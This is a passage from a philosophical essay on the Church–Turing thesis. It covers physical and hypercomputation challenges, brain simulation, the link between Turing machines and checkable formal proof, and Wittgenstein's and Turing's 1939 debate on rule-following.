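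Boker and Dershowitz (2022), in *What is the Church-Turing Thesis?*, collect further objections. One is that Gandy's versions of finite information and local causation do not hold in quantum physics. Pablo Arrighi and Gilles Dowek have repaired the argument for quantum systems by assuming that any measurement has only finitely many possible outcomes and using a quantum version of local causation. Another is that the parts of Gandy's machines all move in step, whereas independent devices may run on different clocks.

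Copeland and Shagrir show how timing could matter with two machines that share a tape. One prints only 1s and the other only 0s, each on the next free square. If no Turing machine can compute the intervals at which they print, then perhaps none can compute the resulting sequence either. This is a good counterexample to the claim that the four principles cover every conceivable device. But the timing must already contain the uncomputable sequence, and nobody has found a clock that would produce it.

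Gandy left out analogue devices, whose quantities vary continuously, but discussed them in an unpublished manuscript of 1993. Suppose an analogue device determines which of the first thousand Turing machines eventually halt, and let B be the number of steps taken by the slowest of those that do. Anyone who knew B, or any larger number, could do without the device by running all thousand machines for that many steps and seeing which had halted. Gandy claimed, as a challenge rather than a theorem, that nobody could design a device that gets all the answers right without already knowing such a number. Tien Kieu, who had proposed a quantum device for such problems, replied that his device could produce the number, with a tiny chance of error, instead of needing it in advance. Copeland and Shagrir mention a thorough critique of Kieu's device but consider the general question open.

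### The physical thesis of Deutsch and Wolfram

In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram independently proposed theses about all physical systems, not only machines. Copeland and Shagrir later combined them into what they call the *Deutsch–Wolfram thesis*, which says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

Deutsch and Wolfram both presented their claims as physical versions of the Church–Turing thesis, but the 1936 thesis concerns what a person can calculate by following instructions, while theirs concerns physical systems such as storms, stars and livers, which follow no instructions. A physical discovery could refute the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis without affecting the 1936 thesis, because it would not change what a clerk can calculate with a pencil.

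Deutsch realised that the words "to any specified degree of accuracy" are necessary. If the water level in a tank can be any real number of centimetres, most possible levels have digits that no Turing machine can print. A Turing machine therefore cannot simulate the tank perfectly, though it can use a level correct to a thousand decimal places. Deutsch's own thesis referred to a universal quantum computer, which he thought could simulate finite physical systems perfectly. A Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer to any accuracy, but perhaps only very slowly.

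The best evidence for the thesis is that scientists routinely use digital computers to calculate approximate predictions from known physical laws, and nobody has found a physical process that can't be approximated this way. The thesis still generalizes from the cases people have studied to all others. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the standard wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that violates the thesis. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. The philosopher Saul Kripke, whom Boker and Dershowitz quote, raised the possibility that the digits of a physical constant, such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, are uncomputable. If so, a device with unlimited time and energy could measure the ratio ever more precisely and print a number that no Turing machine can.

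Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved in 2015 that no algorithm can determine, for every material in a certain class of quantum models, whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next. This does not refute the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, because a system can be easy to simulate even when no algorithm can answer every question about it. For example, a Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine step by step, although no Turing machine can determine in every case whether the imitated one will halt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2023 revision describes the thesis as an open question.

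### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

An accelerating Turing machine has an ordinary machine table, but each step takes half as long as the one before. If the first step takes one moment, the first n steps take

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(n−1) = 2 − 1/2^(n−1) moments.

This is always less than 2, so the machine gets through infinitely many steps within two moments.

Copeland explains how an accelerating machine could determine whether any given Turing machine halts. It first writes 0 on a reserved answer square and then imitates the other machine. If that machine halts, the accelerating machine changes the 0 to 1. If not, the 0 remains. After two moments, the square holds the correct answer. No ordinary Turing machine can do this for every case. The accelerating machine still follows its table, because a machine table puts steps in order without specifying how long they take.

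Müller objects that a machine like this either has no output or leads to a contradiction. He imagines one that computes the digits of π and writes each digit over the previous one on a single square. After two moments the square cannot hold the last digit of π, because there isn't one. One could answer that the description leaves the final contents open, as the philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1962 about a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times. But then, Müller argues, the description does not determine what is on Copeland's answer square either. To get an output, one has to add that the square changes only when the machine changes it, and Müller derives a contradiction by applying this principle to π.

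A weaker principle seems to be enough, namely that if nothing changes a square after some time before the end, its contents are the same at the end. Copeland's machine writes on the answer square at most twice, so the principle settles what that square holds at the end, though not what the π square holds, since the π square never stops changing. Müller concedes that machines answering yes-or-no questions do not produce contradictory results, but objects that the final 0 would have to be an effect of infinitely many steps. It is not clear why it would. The 0 stays because nothing erases it, and a user who knows how the machine works can learn something from it. So Copeland seems right that some conceivable machine could outdo a Turing machine.

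Physics is a much more serious obstacle. If the first step takes one second and each later step takes half as long as the one before, the fiftieth takes less than two millionths of a billionth of a second. Light travels about half a thousandth of a millimetre in that time, but the machine may have to move a whole square. Such a machine would soon violate Gandy's assumptions about size and speed.

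Relativistic computers are harder to dismiss, because the computer never speeds up. According to general relativity, different amounts of time can pass for two observers who take different paths. Mark Hogarth, István Németi and others have used this to describe a setup in which an ordinary computer imitates some Turing machine, running forever if necessary, while its user takes a path on which only a finite time passes, for example into a rotating black hole. The computer sends a signal if the imitated machine halts. A user who has received no signal by a certain moment can conclude that the imitated machine never halts.

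Németi and his colleagues write that their design is "not in conflict with presently accepted scientific principles". Copeland regards it as a counterexample to the premise that all discrete deterministic devices satisfy Gandy's principles. The computer would have to last forever, with as much memory as the calculation needed, and its signal would have to reach the user intact. Müller points out that all existing proposals for outdoing Turing machines involve something infinite, such as memory, speed or precision. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but it does not prove that physics forbids it.

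### Programs that respond to the world

The computer scientists Peter Wegner and Dina Goldin argued that ordinary software already goes beyond Turing machines. In the textbook definition, a Turing machine receives its whole input at the start and gives its output when it halts. But an operating system is not supposed to halt, and what a user types next may depend on what has just appeared on the screen.

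Boker and Dershowitz describe a simple reply, which is to treat each exchange as a separate calculation. For example, a customer with £100 on record asks a cash machine for £30. The program uses the record and the request to calculate an output, "pay £30", and a new record, "£70". The next calculation starts from the new record and the customer's next request. A Turing machine can do each of these calculations if the cash machine can. Turing's choice machines of 1936 already waited for an operator in much the same way. Aaronson, in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, mocks the objection as a simple misunderstanding of the thesis.

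The reply successfully defends the claim about which functions machines can compute, but a list of computable functions leaves out a lot that matters about a device. Petters and Jung (2024), in a preprint on cognitive science and the Church–Turing thesis, accept that interaction, parallel processing and real-time operation add no new computable functions, but argue that these features let programs represent and do things that matter to cognitive science. They compare computable functions to bricks, and say that one can't learn how a house works by studying bricks, even if all bricks are equally good for building.

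Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher, reached a stronger conclusion in *The Irrelevance of Turing Machines to AI* (2002). He traced computers to two older kinds of machine, those that control physical processes, such as automatic looms, and those that operate on abstract things, such as numbers. In his view, AI depends on combining these abilities, and most of what matters about them has nothing to do with Turing machines. For example, a robot catching a ball must keep adjusting its arm as the ball moves, whereas a Turing machine could calculate the same adjustments an hour too late.

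Sloman is right that a Turing machine is a poor guide to designing such a robot. But "irrelevant" is too strong if one wants to know whether any program could solve a given problem. The undecidability proofs apply to a robot's program too, unless the robot's hardware or surroundings do something a Turing machine can't.

### From the universal machine to real computers

The strongest intuitive support for the machine reading is that digital computers exist and resemble universal Turing machines. Corry argues that engineers did not simply build them from Turing's design, as the resemblance might suggest. Before the war Turing worked on two physical calculators, and neither used the idea of a universal machine. In 1937 he worked on an electric multiplier made of relays. In 1939 he began an analogue device for calculating values of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study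 prime numbers. He modelled it on a machine in Liverpool that predicted tides by adding up the movements of pulley wheels, and he could think of no use for it that did not involve the zeta function.

When Turing designed an electronic computer in 1945, he noted that he could not simply reuse the arrangement in his 1936 paper, because with everything stored in a line, the time needed to reach an item grows in proportion to the amount stored. Maurice Wilkes, who built the early EDSAC computer, said in an interview at the age of 96 that nothing in Turing's paper had any practical significance, and that an engineer only needed to hear of the stored-program idea to see its merit. Paulson (2022), who quotes the interview in *On Turing machines*, suspects some jealousy here, as well as Wilkes's lifelong disdain for theory.

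Hodges (2007) gives Turing more credit in *Alan Turing: the logical and physical basis of computing*. He has no doubt that in 1946 Turing saw himself as putting the universal machine into practice. But he also reports that Turing's design report recommended the mathematician John von Neumann's recent plan for a computer and did not cite *On Computable Numbers*.

This history counts against treating the 1936 paper as a blueprint, but it has little bearing on whether Turing machines are a good model of digital computers, because a mathematical model can fit devices whose builders had never heard of it. A more relevant difference is that every real computer has finite memory, while a Turing machine has an unbounded tape. A device with ten bits of memory has only 2^10 = 1,024 possible states, so without input it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself. It could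 print 0 1 0 1 forever, but not a sequence with ever longer runs of 1s. Ordinary computers have vastly more states, and their owners can add storage, so the unbounded tape is a reasonable idealisation, much like giving the clerk endless paper.

### From machines to brains

Several philosophers have argued from the Church–Turing thesis that a digital computer can simulate a brain. John Searle doubts that running a program is enough for having a mind, but he thought the possibility of simulation "follows trivially" from the premise that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be described precisely enough as a set of steps. He attributed this premise to Church. Samuel Guttenplan similarly wrote in 1994 that some Turing machine must be able to mimic the brain if mathematical relationships can describe how the brain's outputs depend on its inputs.

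Copeland, in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, calls this the Church–Turing fallacy. The thesis concerns what a clerk can calculate, not what a brain does. He also gives a counterexample to the premises that Searle and Guttenplan used. Turing described *O-machines* in his 1938 doctoral thesis. They are Turing machines with an extra basic operation that an "oracle" performs by unspecified means. One such operation determines whether any given Turing machine halts on a given input. An O-machine with this operation works in precisely described steps, and a well-defined mathematical function relates its outputs to its inputs, but no Turing machine can simulate it.

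Searle could say that by "steps" he meant steps a clerk could carry out. The Church–Turing thesis would then apply, but he would need to show that the brain's activity can be described in such steps. Whether it can is the main point in dispute, and facts about clerks cannot settle it.

One can repair the argument by stating what it needs:

1. The brain is a finite physical system, and a simulation of it, with suitable input, would reproduce everything relevant to thinking.
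2. A Turing machine can simulate the brain to any specified degree of accuracy.
3. Some finite degree of accuracy is enough to preserve what is relevant to thinking.
4. If chance plays a part in the brain, a good imitation of chance will do instead.
5. A digital computer can have enough memory and speed to run the simulation.

The first four premises lead to the conclusion that a Turing machine can simulate a brain in every respect relevant to thinking, and the fifth extends this to digital computers. The Church–Turing thesis is not one of the premises.

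There is no serious doubt that the brain is a finite physical system. The effects of injury, drugs and anaesthesia on thought strongly support the rest of the first premise, although people who believe in a separate, non-physical mind will reject it. The simulation may also have to include the body and some of its surroundings, which would make it larger but no different in principle.

The physical premise is that a Turing machine can simulate the brain. It follows from the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, but it could be true even if that thesis were false, because uncomputable processes might exist only in places unlike a brain. Gandy's theorem answers the objection that brains work in parallel and Turing machines do not, but it covers only discrete deterministic devices. Voltages and chemical concentrations in nerve cells vary continuously, at least on ordinary descriptions, and chance may affect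 them. The premise has better support from the known physics and chemistry of cells, which seems open to approximate calculation. The physicist Roger Penrose disagrees with the premise. He holds that the physical universe is partly uncomputable and thinks that the brain makes use of this (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak 2018, *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*). Nobody has identified an uncomputable process in the brain, so the premise is probably true, but evidence could still show it to be false.

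Finite accuracy is probably also enough. Brains are noisy, and people keep thinking despite constant small disturbances. If a simulation's errors are smaller than those disturbances, it is hard to see how they could make the difference between thinking and not thinking. The errors could still grow and change what the simulated brain does next. The simulation would then follow a course that the original brain might have taken, rather than the one it took. That would be a failure if the aim were to predict what a particular person will say next week, but it matters much less if the aim is to reproduce how a brain works.

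Much the same is true of randomness. Turing noted in 1948 that a machine could use the digits of π in place of a random process and superficially appear partly random. The substitution would fail only if some part of thinking depended on true randomness in a way that no good imitation could match, and there is no obvious reason to expect this.

Even a proof of the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis would not settle the premise about memory and speed, which is a question of engineering. The thesis could hold even if simulating one second of brain activity took longer than the age of the universe. The computer scientist Andrew Yao described a stronger claim, often called the *extended Church–Turing thesis*. It implies that if any device takes T steps on a problem, a Turing machine needs no more than about T^k, where k is fixed for that problem. With k = 2, for example, a thousand steps become at most about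 a million. Quantum computers may be a counterexample, since nobody knows how to make ordinary computers match them efficiently on every problem. If thinking relied on large-scale quantum computation, an ordinary computer might be able to simulate it only in principle, but there is little evidence that thinking works this way. Settling the premise would also require knowing how much detail a simulation has to include, which no theorem about Turing machines establishes.

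Even if all five premises are true, it follows only that a computer could simulate a brain, not that the simulation would think. And if the physical premise is false, machines might still be able to think. Copeland points out that the brain might be an O-machine. It would then still be a computing machine that works on symbols in steps, but with one basic operation that Turing machines lack. Engineers who discovered the physical process behind that operation might be able to use it themselves.

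## The case that a Turing machine defines a formal system that anyone can check

In a 1933 lecture, three years before Turing's paper appeared, Kurt Gödel said that purely formal rules of inference "refer only to the outward structure of the formulas, not to their meaning" (quoted by Sieg). A person who knew no mathematics, or a machine, could therefore apply them. Gödel thought this gave proofs the highest possible degree of exactness, because nobody could doubt whether a rule applied to a particular case.

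Gödel had reason to want a more precise account of such rules because *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* (1931) covered only certain systems. It had shown that these systems contain statements of arithmetic that they neither prove nor refute, but a critic could still hope that somebody would invent a different kind of system without such gaps. To rule that out, Gödel had to make a claim about every possible formal system, much as Turing had to make one about every possible method.

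The claim is true only if some sets of axioms and rules don't count as formal systems. For example, a system whose axioms are all the true statements of arithmetic would prove every truth of arithmetic in one line, but nobody could use it, because there is no general method for telling which statements are axioms. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* excludes this system by requiring methods for recognising axioms and correct applications of the rules. That definition therefore depends on what counts as a method.

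In a note of 1963, Gödel credited Turing with making possible a "precise and unquestionably adequate definition" of a formal system. With that definition, Gödel could state his theorems in full generality: every consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statements undecided, and none can prove its own consistency. A year later, in a passage Sieg also quotes, he explained that Turing had analysed the concept of a mechanical procedure and shown it to be equivalent to that of a Turing machine. The formal-system reading takes defining formal systems to be the main purpose of a Turing machine.

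### Why a proof has to be checkable

A small formal system illustrates what Gödel meant. Its three symbols are I, + and =. The letters x, y and z below stand for any rows of strokes.

- Axiom: I + I = II
- Rule 1: from x + y = z, derive xI + y = zI
- Rule 2: from x + y = z, derive x + yI = zI

Here is a proof of II + II = IIII:

1. I + I = II (the axiom)
2. II + I = III (from line 1 by rule 1)
3. II + II = IIII (from line 2 by rule 2)

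A child who had never heard of addition could check line 3 by comparing it with line 2 and seeing that line 3 has one more stroke just before the equals sign and one more at the end.

Church (1956), in *Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, set four requirements for formal systems. There must be effective methods for telling whether a mark is one of the symbols, whether a row of symbols is a proper formula ("+ I = =" is not), whether a formula is an axiom, and whether a step follows the rules. Together they guarantee a method for checking whether any given sequence of formulas is a proof. For a rigorous definition of "effective", Church referred readers to his own 1936 paper and Turing's.

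Church defended these requirements by considering what happens when one person tries to convince another. Suppose a speaker presents a sequence of formulas as a proof, and the listener has no sure way to tell whether it is one. The listener may then "fairly demand a proof" that it is, and refuse to be convinced until the speaker gives one. Church thought that this extra proof should count as part of the original one, and that the system should change to include it. But if the listener has no sure way to recognise the extra proof either, the listener can make the same demand again. The demands stop only when the listener can check what is on the page. Church concluded that a proof must convince anyone who accepts its assumptions, without further proof.

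This seems right about formal systems, but ordinary mathematics rarely meets this ideal. Kahle (2019) notes in *Is There a "Hilbert Thesis"?* that the proofs in research papers are far from formal, although mathematicians generally assume that someone could formalise them in principle. Readers often find them convincing anyway. Church's argument explains what a sceptical reader could ask for if an informal proof didn't convince them, and what proof checkers such as Lean test.

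Church also assumed that people can always tell whether two marks are the same symbol, and so set aside problems such as illegible handwriting. According to *"Surveyability" in Hilbert, Wittgenstein and Turing*, Turing's demand that a person recognise each symbol at a glance has a similar purpose, since it lets people share a calculation without endless disputes about the result. The agreement view treats this as much more important than Church did.

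### Checking a proof and finding one

Church pointed out that a method for recognising proofs is not necessarily a method for recognising theorems. The stroke system has both. Each rule adds one stroke after the equals sign, so a theorem with n strokes after the sign has a proof of exactly n − 1 lines. Each line after the first comes from one of two rules, so there are at most 2^(n−2) proofs to try, which is four when n = 4. If none of them ends in the formula being checked, that formula is not a theorem.

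First-order logic is harder because its rules can shorten formulas as well as lengthen them. One common rule derives B from A and "if A then B", and A may be a thousand times as long as B. A short theorem may therefore need a very long proof. No machine can calculate, for every formula, a length within which the formula must have a proof if it has one. If a machine could, another could try every sequence of symbols up to that length and so solve the decision problem.

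Checking a given proof, by contrast, always ends, because the proof has finitely many lines and each needs only a finite comparison. A machine can therefore find every theorem eventually by going through all sequences of symbols in order of length, checking whether each is a proof, and printing the last formula of those that are. In a 1939 passage that Sieg discusses, Turing used the word "ingenuity" for the ability to see which steps are more useful for proving a particular statement. Exhaustive search needs no ingenuity, but it takes an impractical amount of time, since even with only ten symbols there are 10^100 sequences of length 100, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

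Sieg reports that Gödel described two machines of this kind to his logic students at Notre Dame in 1939. One has a crank, and each turn makes it write down another valid formula of first-order logic. Every valid formula appears if one keeps turning, so a formula that is missing so far may still appear later. The other is a typewriter that rings a bell whenever someone types a valid formula and otherwise stays silent, so silence shows that the formula is not valid. Gödel said that one could build the typewriter for the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", but not for all of first-order logic.

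Gödel called the crank machine a "thinking machine in the literal sense", since it would completely replace thinking in deriving these formulas. That seems too generous, because the machine would produce every valid formula but couldn't pick out the few that anyone wanted to know about. In the same lecture, Gödel argued that because the typewriter was impossible, no machine would ever replace the human mind. This argument also assumes that people can do what the typewriter can't, and the decision problem itself gives no reason to believe that.

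### Turning a machine table into rules of proof

For any formal system whose proofs a Turing machine can check, some Turing machine can list the theorems by exhaustive search. This is half of the link between formal systems and Turing machines. The other half goes from a machine to a system of proof.

Since each step of an automatic machine, in Turing's sense, depends only on its current configuration, one can treat each snapshot of the machine as a line in a proof, the starting snapshot as the axiom, and the machine table as the rules. To write the snapshots of the machine that prints 0 1 0 1, put the name of the current state just before the scanned square and use a dot for a blank. Its four rules become rules for replacing the end of a line:

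- Replace q1 · with 0 q2 ·
- Replace q2 · with · q3 ·
- Replace q3 · with 1 q4 ·
- Replace q4 · with · q1 ·

The machine's first four steps are now a proof of five lines:

| Line | Snapshot | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | q1 · | axiom |
| 2 | 0 q2 · | from line 1 by the q1 rule |
| 3 | 0 · q3 · | from line 2 by the q2 rule |
| 4 | 0 · 1 q4 · | from line 3 by the q3 rule |
| 5 | 0 · 1 · q1 · | from line 4 by the q4 rule |

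Anyone can check line 4 by finding "q3 ·" at the end of line 3 and seeing that "1 q4 ·" has replaced it. They don't need a tape or a scanner, or to know that the digits belong to the number one third. The state is now a mark on the page too, much like Turing's note of instructions. Post defined Turing machines by replacement rules like these in 1947, and Sieg prefers Post's version partly because it represents states of mind physically.

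If a machine prints a list of formulas, we can add a rule that derives each formula from the snapshot in which the machine has just finished printing it. The theorems of the new system are exactly the snapshots and the formulas on the list. So a Turing machine can list the theorems of any formal system, and any list of formulas that a Turing machine can print consists of theorems of some formal system.

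The two still differ, because an automatic machine's table allows at most one next line, whereas both rules of the stroke system apply to every line. Someone looking for a proof usually has to choose among many permitted steps, but a person checking it doesn't, because whoever found the proof has already chosen them.

### Turing's second argument

Turing used the link between proof and computation in argument II of section 9 of his 1936 paper, where he gave a second definition of computability, based on proof in first-order logic. Roughly, a sequence of 0s and 1s is computable in this sense if some formula describes it and lets us prove, for every n, either that the n-th digit is 0 or that it is 1, but not both.

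Turing then showed that this definition picks out the same sequences as his machines do. Given such a formula, a machine can list everything provable from it until it reaches a statement that the first digit is 0 or that it is 1. The machine prints that digit and does the same for the next. Each search ends because one of the two statements is always provable. Conversely, a logical formula can describe any machine's table, and each digit the machine prints follows from that description. Turing only remarked on this converse in section 9 and constructed such a formula later, in his treatment of the decision problem. He offered the result as additional support for his thesis, in case readers found the definition by proof more intuitive than the one by machines.

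A few months earlier, Church had published a similar argument that covered any logic whose rules are effectively calculable, not one particular logic. He argued that any function one can calculate in such a logic is recursive, "recursive" being one of his precise replacements for "effectively calculable". The argument works only if each rule is recursive too. Church said he would interpret the requirement on the rules this way, and gave little further support. A reader who doubts that everything effectively calculable is recursive will have the same doubt about the rules. Sieg called this step the "stumbling block" in Church's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers Turing's argument for this reason. Turing named one logic, so he could specify a machine that finds everything provable in it.

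The weakness of Turing's version is that someone might calculate in a way that first-order logic can't express. Argument II alone gives no reason to think this is impossible.

### Kripke's derivation of the thesis

Saul Kripke tried to supply that reason. Kripke (2000), in *From the Church-Turing Thesis to the First-Order Algorithm Theorem*, doubted that Turing's analysis of a person calculating could meet modern standards of rigour as the proof of a theorem, though others had described it that way. He proposed a simple theorem that would cover people and machines alike. In the version he published in 2013, the Church–Turing thesis follows from Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929. The argument goes like this:

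1. A computation is a deduction. The instructions and the input are its premises, and each step follows from them.
2. One can state the premises and the steps in the language of first-order logic, with a sign for "is identical to".
3. If a first-order statement follows from first-order premises, there is a formal proof of it from those premises. This is the completeness theorem.
4. A Turing machine can find every such proof, as Turing showed.
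5. Therefore a Turing machine can get the result of any computation that a person can carry out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first premise with two instructions. One puts the number 2 in a storage location r, and the next adds 3 to whatever r contains. The instructions and a little arithmetic imply that r then contains 5.

Copeland objects in the same entry that this is true of carrying out any instructions, including some that no human computer could follow, so Kripke has not identified anything special about computation. One such instruction is "for each n, write 1 if the n-th Turing machine eventually halts, and 0 if it does not". If the seventh machine never halts, that fact and the instruction together imply that one should write 0 in seventh place. But deducing every digit would require all the facts of this kind as premises, and no machine can list them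 all. Kripke's conclusion therefore follows only with the added assumption that there are finitely many premises or that some machine can list them. This assumption is modest, because an effective method has finitely many instructions and the person following it starts with a finite amount of information.

Logicians call the second premise, or stronger claims like it, "Hilbert's thesis". Kahle traces the name to a suggestion by Martin Davis that Jon Barwise published in 1977. Hilbert never stated such a thesis, and his 1928 textbook with Ackermann argued for going beyond first-order logic. Second-order logic can also express "for every property", but it follows from Gödel's work that no formal system can prove all and only its valid formulas. If some computation had steps that people could state only in second-order terms, the completeness theorem would not guarantee a formal proof of its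 result.

There is a lot of evidence that first-order logic is enough. Logicians have formalised a vast number of ordinary proofs in it, and they can encode essentially all known mathematical arguments in the standard axioms of set theory, which are first-order. But the result is often unnatural. Barwise gives the example of groups (collections with an operation similar to addition) in which adding any element to itself enough times gives zero. "Enough times" refers to whole numbers, and the first-order language of groups has no way to refer to them, so one has to add a theory of whole numbers.

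Yehuda Rav, whose work Kahle discusses, argues more generally that formalising a proof is like crossing a one-way bridge, because nobody can recover the original ideas and their connections from the formal version. This is a serious objection to treating formal proofs as a full account of mathematical understanding. But it hardly affects Kripke's argument, because he says that for his purpose the thesis can be restricted to the steps of a computation, and a step such as "write 5 and carry 1" has little meaning that formalising could lose.

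According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Alonzo Church*, Church had a different reservation about the completeness theorem. He objected that it is non-constructive, so he claimed to have shown only that provability, not validity, is undecidable. The same objection could apply to Kripke's argument, which requires only that a proof exist, since a machine can then search until it finds one. Someone who accepts only constructive reasoning may not agree that the completeness theorem shows the search will end.

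Kripke thought that his theorem obviously covers every computation known so far. He admitted that covering all likely future computations requires a further thesis, which he said all contemporary logicians believe. So he has replaced one unproved claim with another. This is still progress, because the new claim is about what people can express in a certain language, whereas Turing's first argument relies on how much they can see and remember. An error in one would not automatically undermine the other.

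Turing would probably not have called either argument a proof. In 1954 he discussed a close relative of his thesis, which uses puzzles about substituting symbols instead of machines, and wrote that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof". He compared the phrase "systematic method" to the word "vegetable", which people understand well enough in ordinary cases but not in cases like rhubarb or streptococci. But vagueness alone doesn't rule out a proof. The logician Elliott Mendelson pointed out in 1990 that logicians have a clear proof of the converse thesis, that people can calculate whatever a Turing machine can, even though it involves the same informal notion.

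### What this reading owes to the human one

An observation Gödel made in 1936 might seem to let us justify Turing's definition by facts about formal systems alone, without the clerk. A stronger system usually proves more theorems, but it does not make more functions computable. If one can calculate a function's values by proofs in a formal system that contains arithmetic, one can already calculate them by proofs in arithmetic. In 1946 Gödel called computability "absolute" for this reason, and thought that much of its importance came from not depending on the choice of system.

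However, proving this for every formal system requires a precise definition of "formal". If that definition uses Turing machines or recursive functions, the result isn't an independent reason to think that Turing machines capture what is computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Kurt Gödel* attributes this objection to Sieg. Sieg's solution is to begin with a person who calculates mechanically. He writes in a note that formal systems were supposed to guarantee a minimal level of agreement between people that they could verify mechanically. If so, an account of checkable proof has to describe the checker, and section 9 of Turing's paper does this.

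This makes the formal-system reading more an application of the human reading than a rival to it. But it does add a reason to care about calculation by rote even when nobody needs a numerical result. Rote steps are the ones a reader can verify without relying on the writer's insight.

### What the symbols mean

Suber's *Formal Systems and Machines* describes a digital computer as a formal system in physical form. The input corresponds to the axioms, the program to the rules, the output to the theorems, and the computation to a proof. Suber also notes that the same byte can have several interpretations. For example, 01000001 is the number 65 in binary and the capital letter A in the usual code for text.

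The stroke system has the same feature. In the obvious interpretation, a row of n strokes means the number n and + means addition, so II + II = IIII means 2 + 2 = 4. But a row of n strokes can also mean the number 2^n, with + meaning multiplication. The same line then means 4 × 4 = 16, which is also true, and so is every other theorem. Church calls an interpretation sound if it makes the axioms true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood. Both interpretations are sound. A third, in which n strokes mean n and + means multiplication, is not, because the axiom would mean 1 × 1 = 2. So the axioms and rules rule out some interpretations, but they don't single out one sound interpretation.

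Church therefore assigned meanings in a separate set of semantical rules. He required that a proof not use them, partly because people can be surer about the shapes of formulas than about any interpretation. On the formal-system reading, a computer running the stroke system carries out steps that anyone can check, but those steps don't determine whether its output is about sums or products.

The rules of a formal system don't determine what its symbols mean, but this doesn't show whether a person or machine using the system understands them. A woman who writes out the three-line proof with pencil and paper uses the same rules as the computer, and she may still know that she is adding 2 and 2.

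One could reply that she learned what the strokes mean by counting things, while the computer has only the strokes. That may be true of many computers, but it is a fact about how they are connected to the world, and a machine may include connections that are not part of its formal system. Suppose a device has a camera, writes one stroke for each apple on two tables, derives the total, and fetches a box with that many compartments. With two apples on each table, it fetches a box for four apples, not sixteen, so its use of the strokes fits addition and not the multiplication of powers of two. A definition of checkable proof does not settle whether such connections could ever amount to understanding, which is a question about meaning and minds.

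A computer can follow its program exactly without reasoning like a careful logician. A weather program may carry out every operation on bits correctly and still predict sun on a day when it rains. Suber similarly argues that if computers can think, their states will correspond to theorems of some formal system, so artificial intelligence will in one sense be a logical problem "even if 'intelligence' is not logical".

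## The case that correct calculation depends on human agreement

People who have learned the rules of the stroke system can check the proof that II + II = IIII, and they will nearly always reach the same verdict. The formal-system reading assumes this agreement. Church argued that listeners stop demanding further proof once they can check what is on the page, but two listeners who apply the same rule differently will disagree about the same page. On the agreement view, what counts as a correct step depends on a shared practice of following and checking rules, and more exact rules cannot replace that practice.

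The view comes mainly from Wittgenstein's later work. Assessing it requires distinguishing people's agreement to adopt a definition, such as Turing's, from their agreement in applying any rule.

### Adopting a definition

In 1948 Turing wrote that his account of "purely mechanical" calculation was so well established that it was "now agreed amongst logicians", in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. The article in which he preferred "propaganda" to proof, *Solvable and Unsolvable Problems* (1954), explains why agreement matters here. In one of its puzzles about substituting symbols, the player may replace WBW with B, and BW with WBBW, and has to turn WBW into WBBBW. Three moves are enough:

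WBW → WWBBW → WWBWBBW → WBBBW

The claim Turing thought needed propaganda was that any puzzle can be converted into one of this kind. He described its status as "something between a theorem and a definition". It is a theorem if we already know exactly what a puzzle is, but if we don't, accepting it partly settles what we will mean by the word. Copeland, who edited the article, suggests that Turing would perhaps have said much the same about the Church–Turing thesis.

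Agreement of this kind has limited consequences. If half of all logicians had rejected Turing's definition, they would have used the phrase "effective method" differently, but still no Turing machine could have solved the decision problem. Turing's propaganda also included arguments, such as his analysis of a clerk at work, which people can judge on their merits.

The agreement view concerns how people apply a definition once they have adopted it. Someone who accepts Turing's definition still has to find the line of a machine table that applies and do what it requires. If two people disagree about which line applies or what it requires, a further definition may not help, because they would have to apply that one too.

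### Wittgenstein and Turing in 1939

Turing regularly attended Wittgenstein's 1939 Cambridge lectures on the foundations of mathematics, and Lupacchini (2026) discusses their exchanges in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*. Nobody mentioned Turing machines by name, but much of the argument was about what it means to calculate correctly.

Turing suggested that a multiplication is like an experiment, since in both cases one wants to see what will happen in the end. Wittgenstein objected that the rules of multiplication already determine which result is right. If a balance tips the unexpected way, a physicist learns something about the weights, but if a pupil works out 13 × 14 and gets 172, the teacher learns something only about the pupil. He compared accepted calculations to measures that people keep in an archive as standards.

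Turing noted that there are infinitely many multiplications and asked about the ones not in the archive. Wittgenstein replied that this is like counting to a number nobody has counted to before. He said that people have a general rule and a few examples, and when a new case comes up, "The fact is that we recognize it."

The wording of a rule may settle less than it seems to. Wittgenstein imagined someone giving the rules for moving chess pieces without mentioning the edge of the board. Turing remarked that the teacher would not move a piece off the board, but a pupil might. The teacher can add a rule about the edge, but that rule may leave something else unsaid. Turing also remarked that reinterpreting rules is not a serious issue in practice, and Wittgenstein called this very important. He seems to have thought it solved the problem, because people who have learned to count go on in the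 same way without interpreting anything, and a rule needs no other support.

Wittgenstein and Turing disagreed more sharply about contradictions. Wittgenstein thought that a contradiction does no harm while it stays hidden, and that people who find one can refuse to draw conclusions from it. Turing correctly replied that people could reach any conclusion they liked without going through the contradiction. Suppose a system proves p in one place and not-p in another. An engineer can derive "p or the bridge is safe" from p, and then derive "the bridge is safe" from that and not-p. The engineer never writes down "p and not-p", so a policy of ignoring contradictions would not prevent the error. A plausible agreement view therefore has to allow that rules can have consequences their users haven't noticed.

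### Humans who calculate

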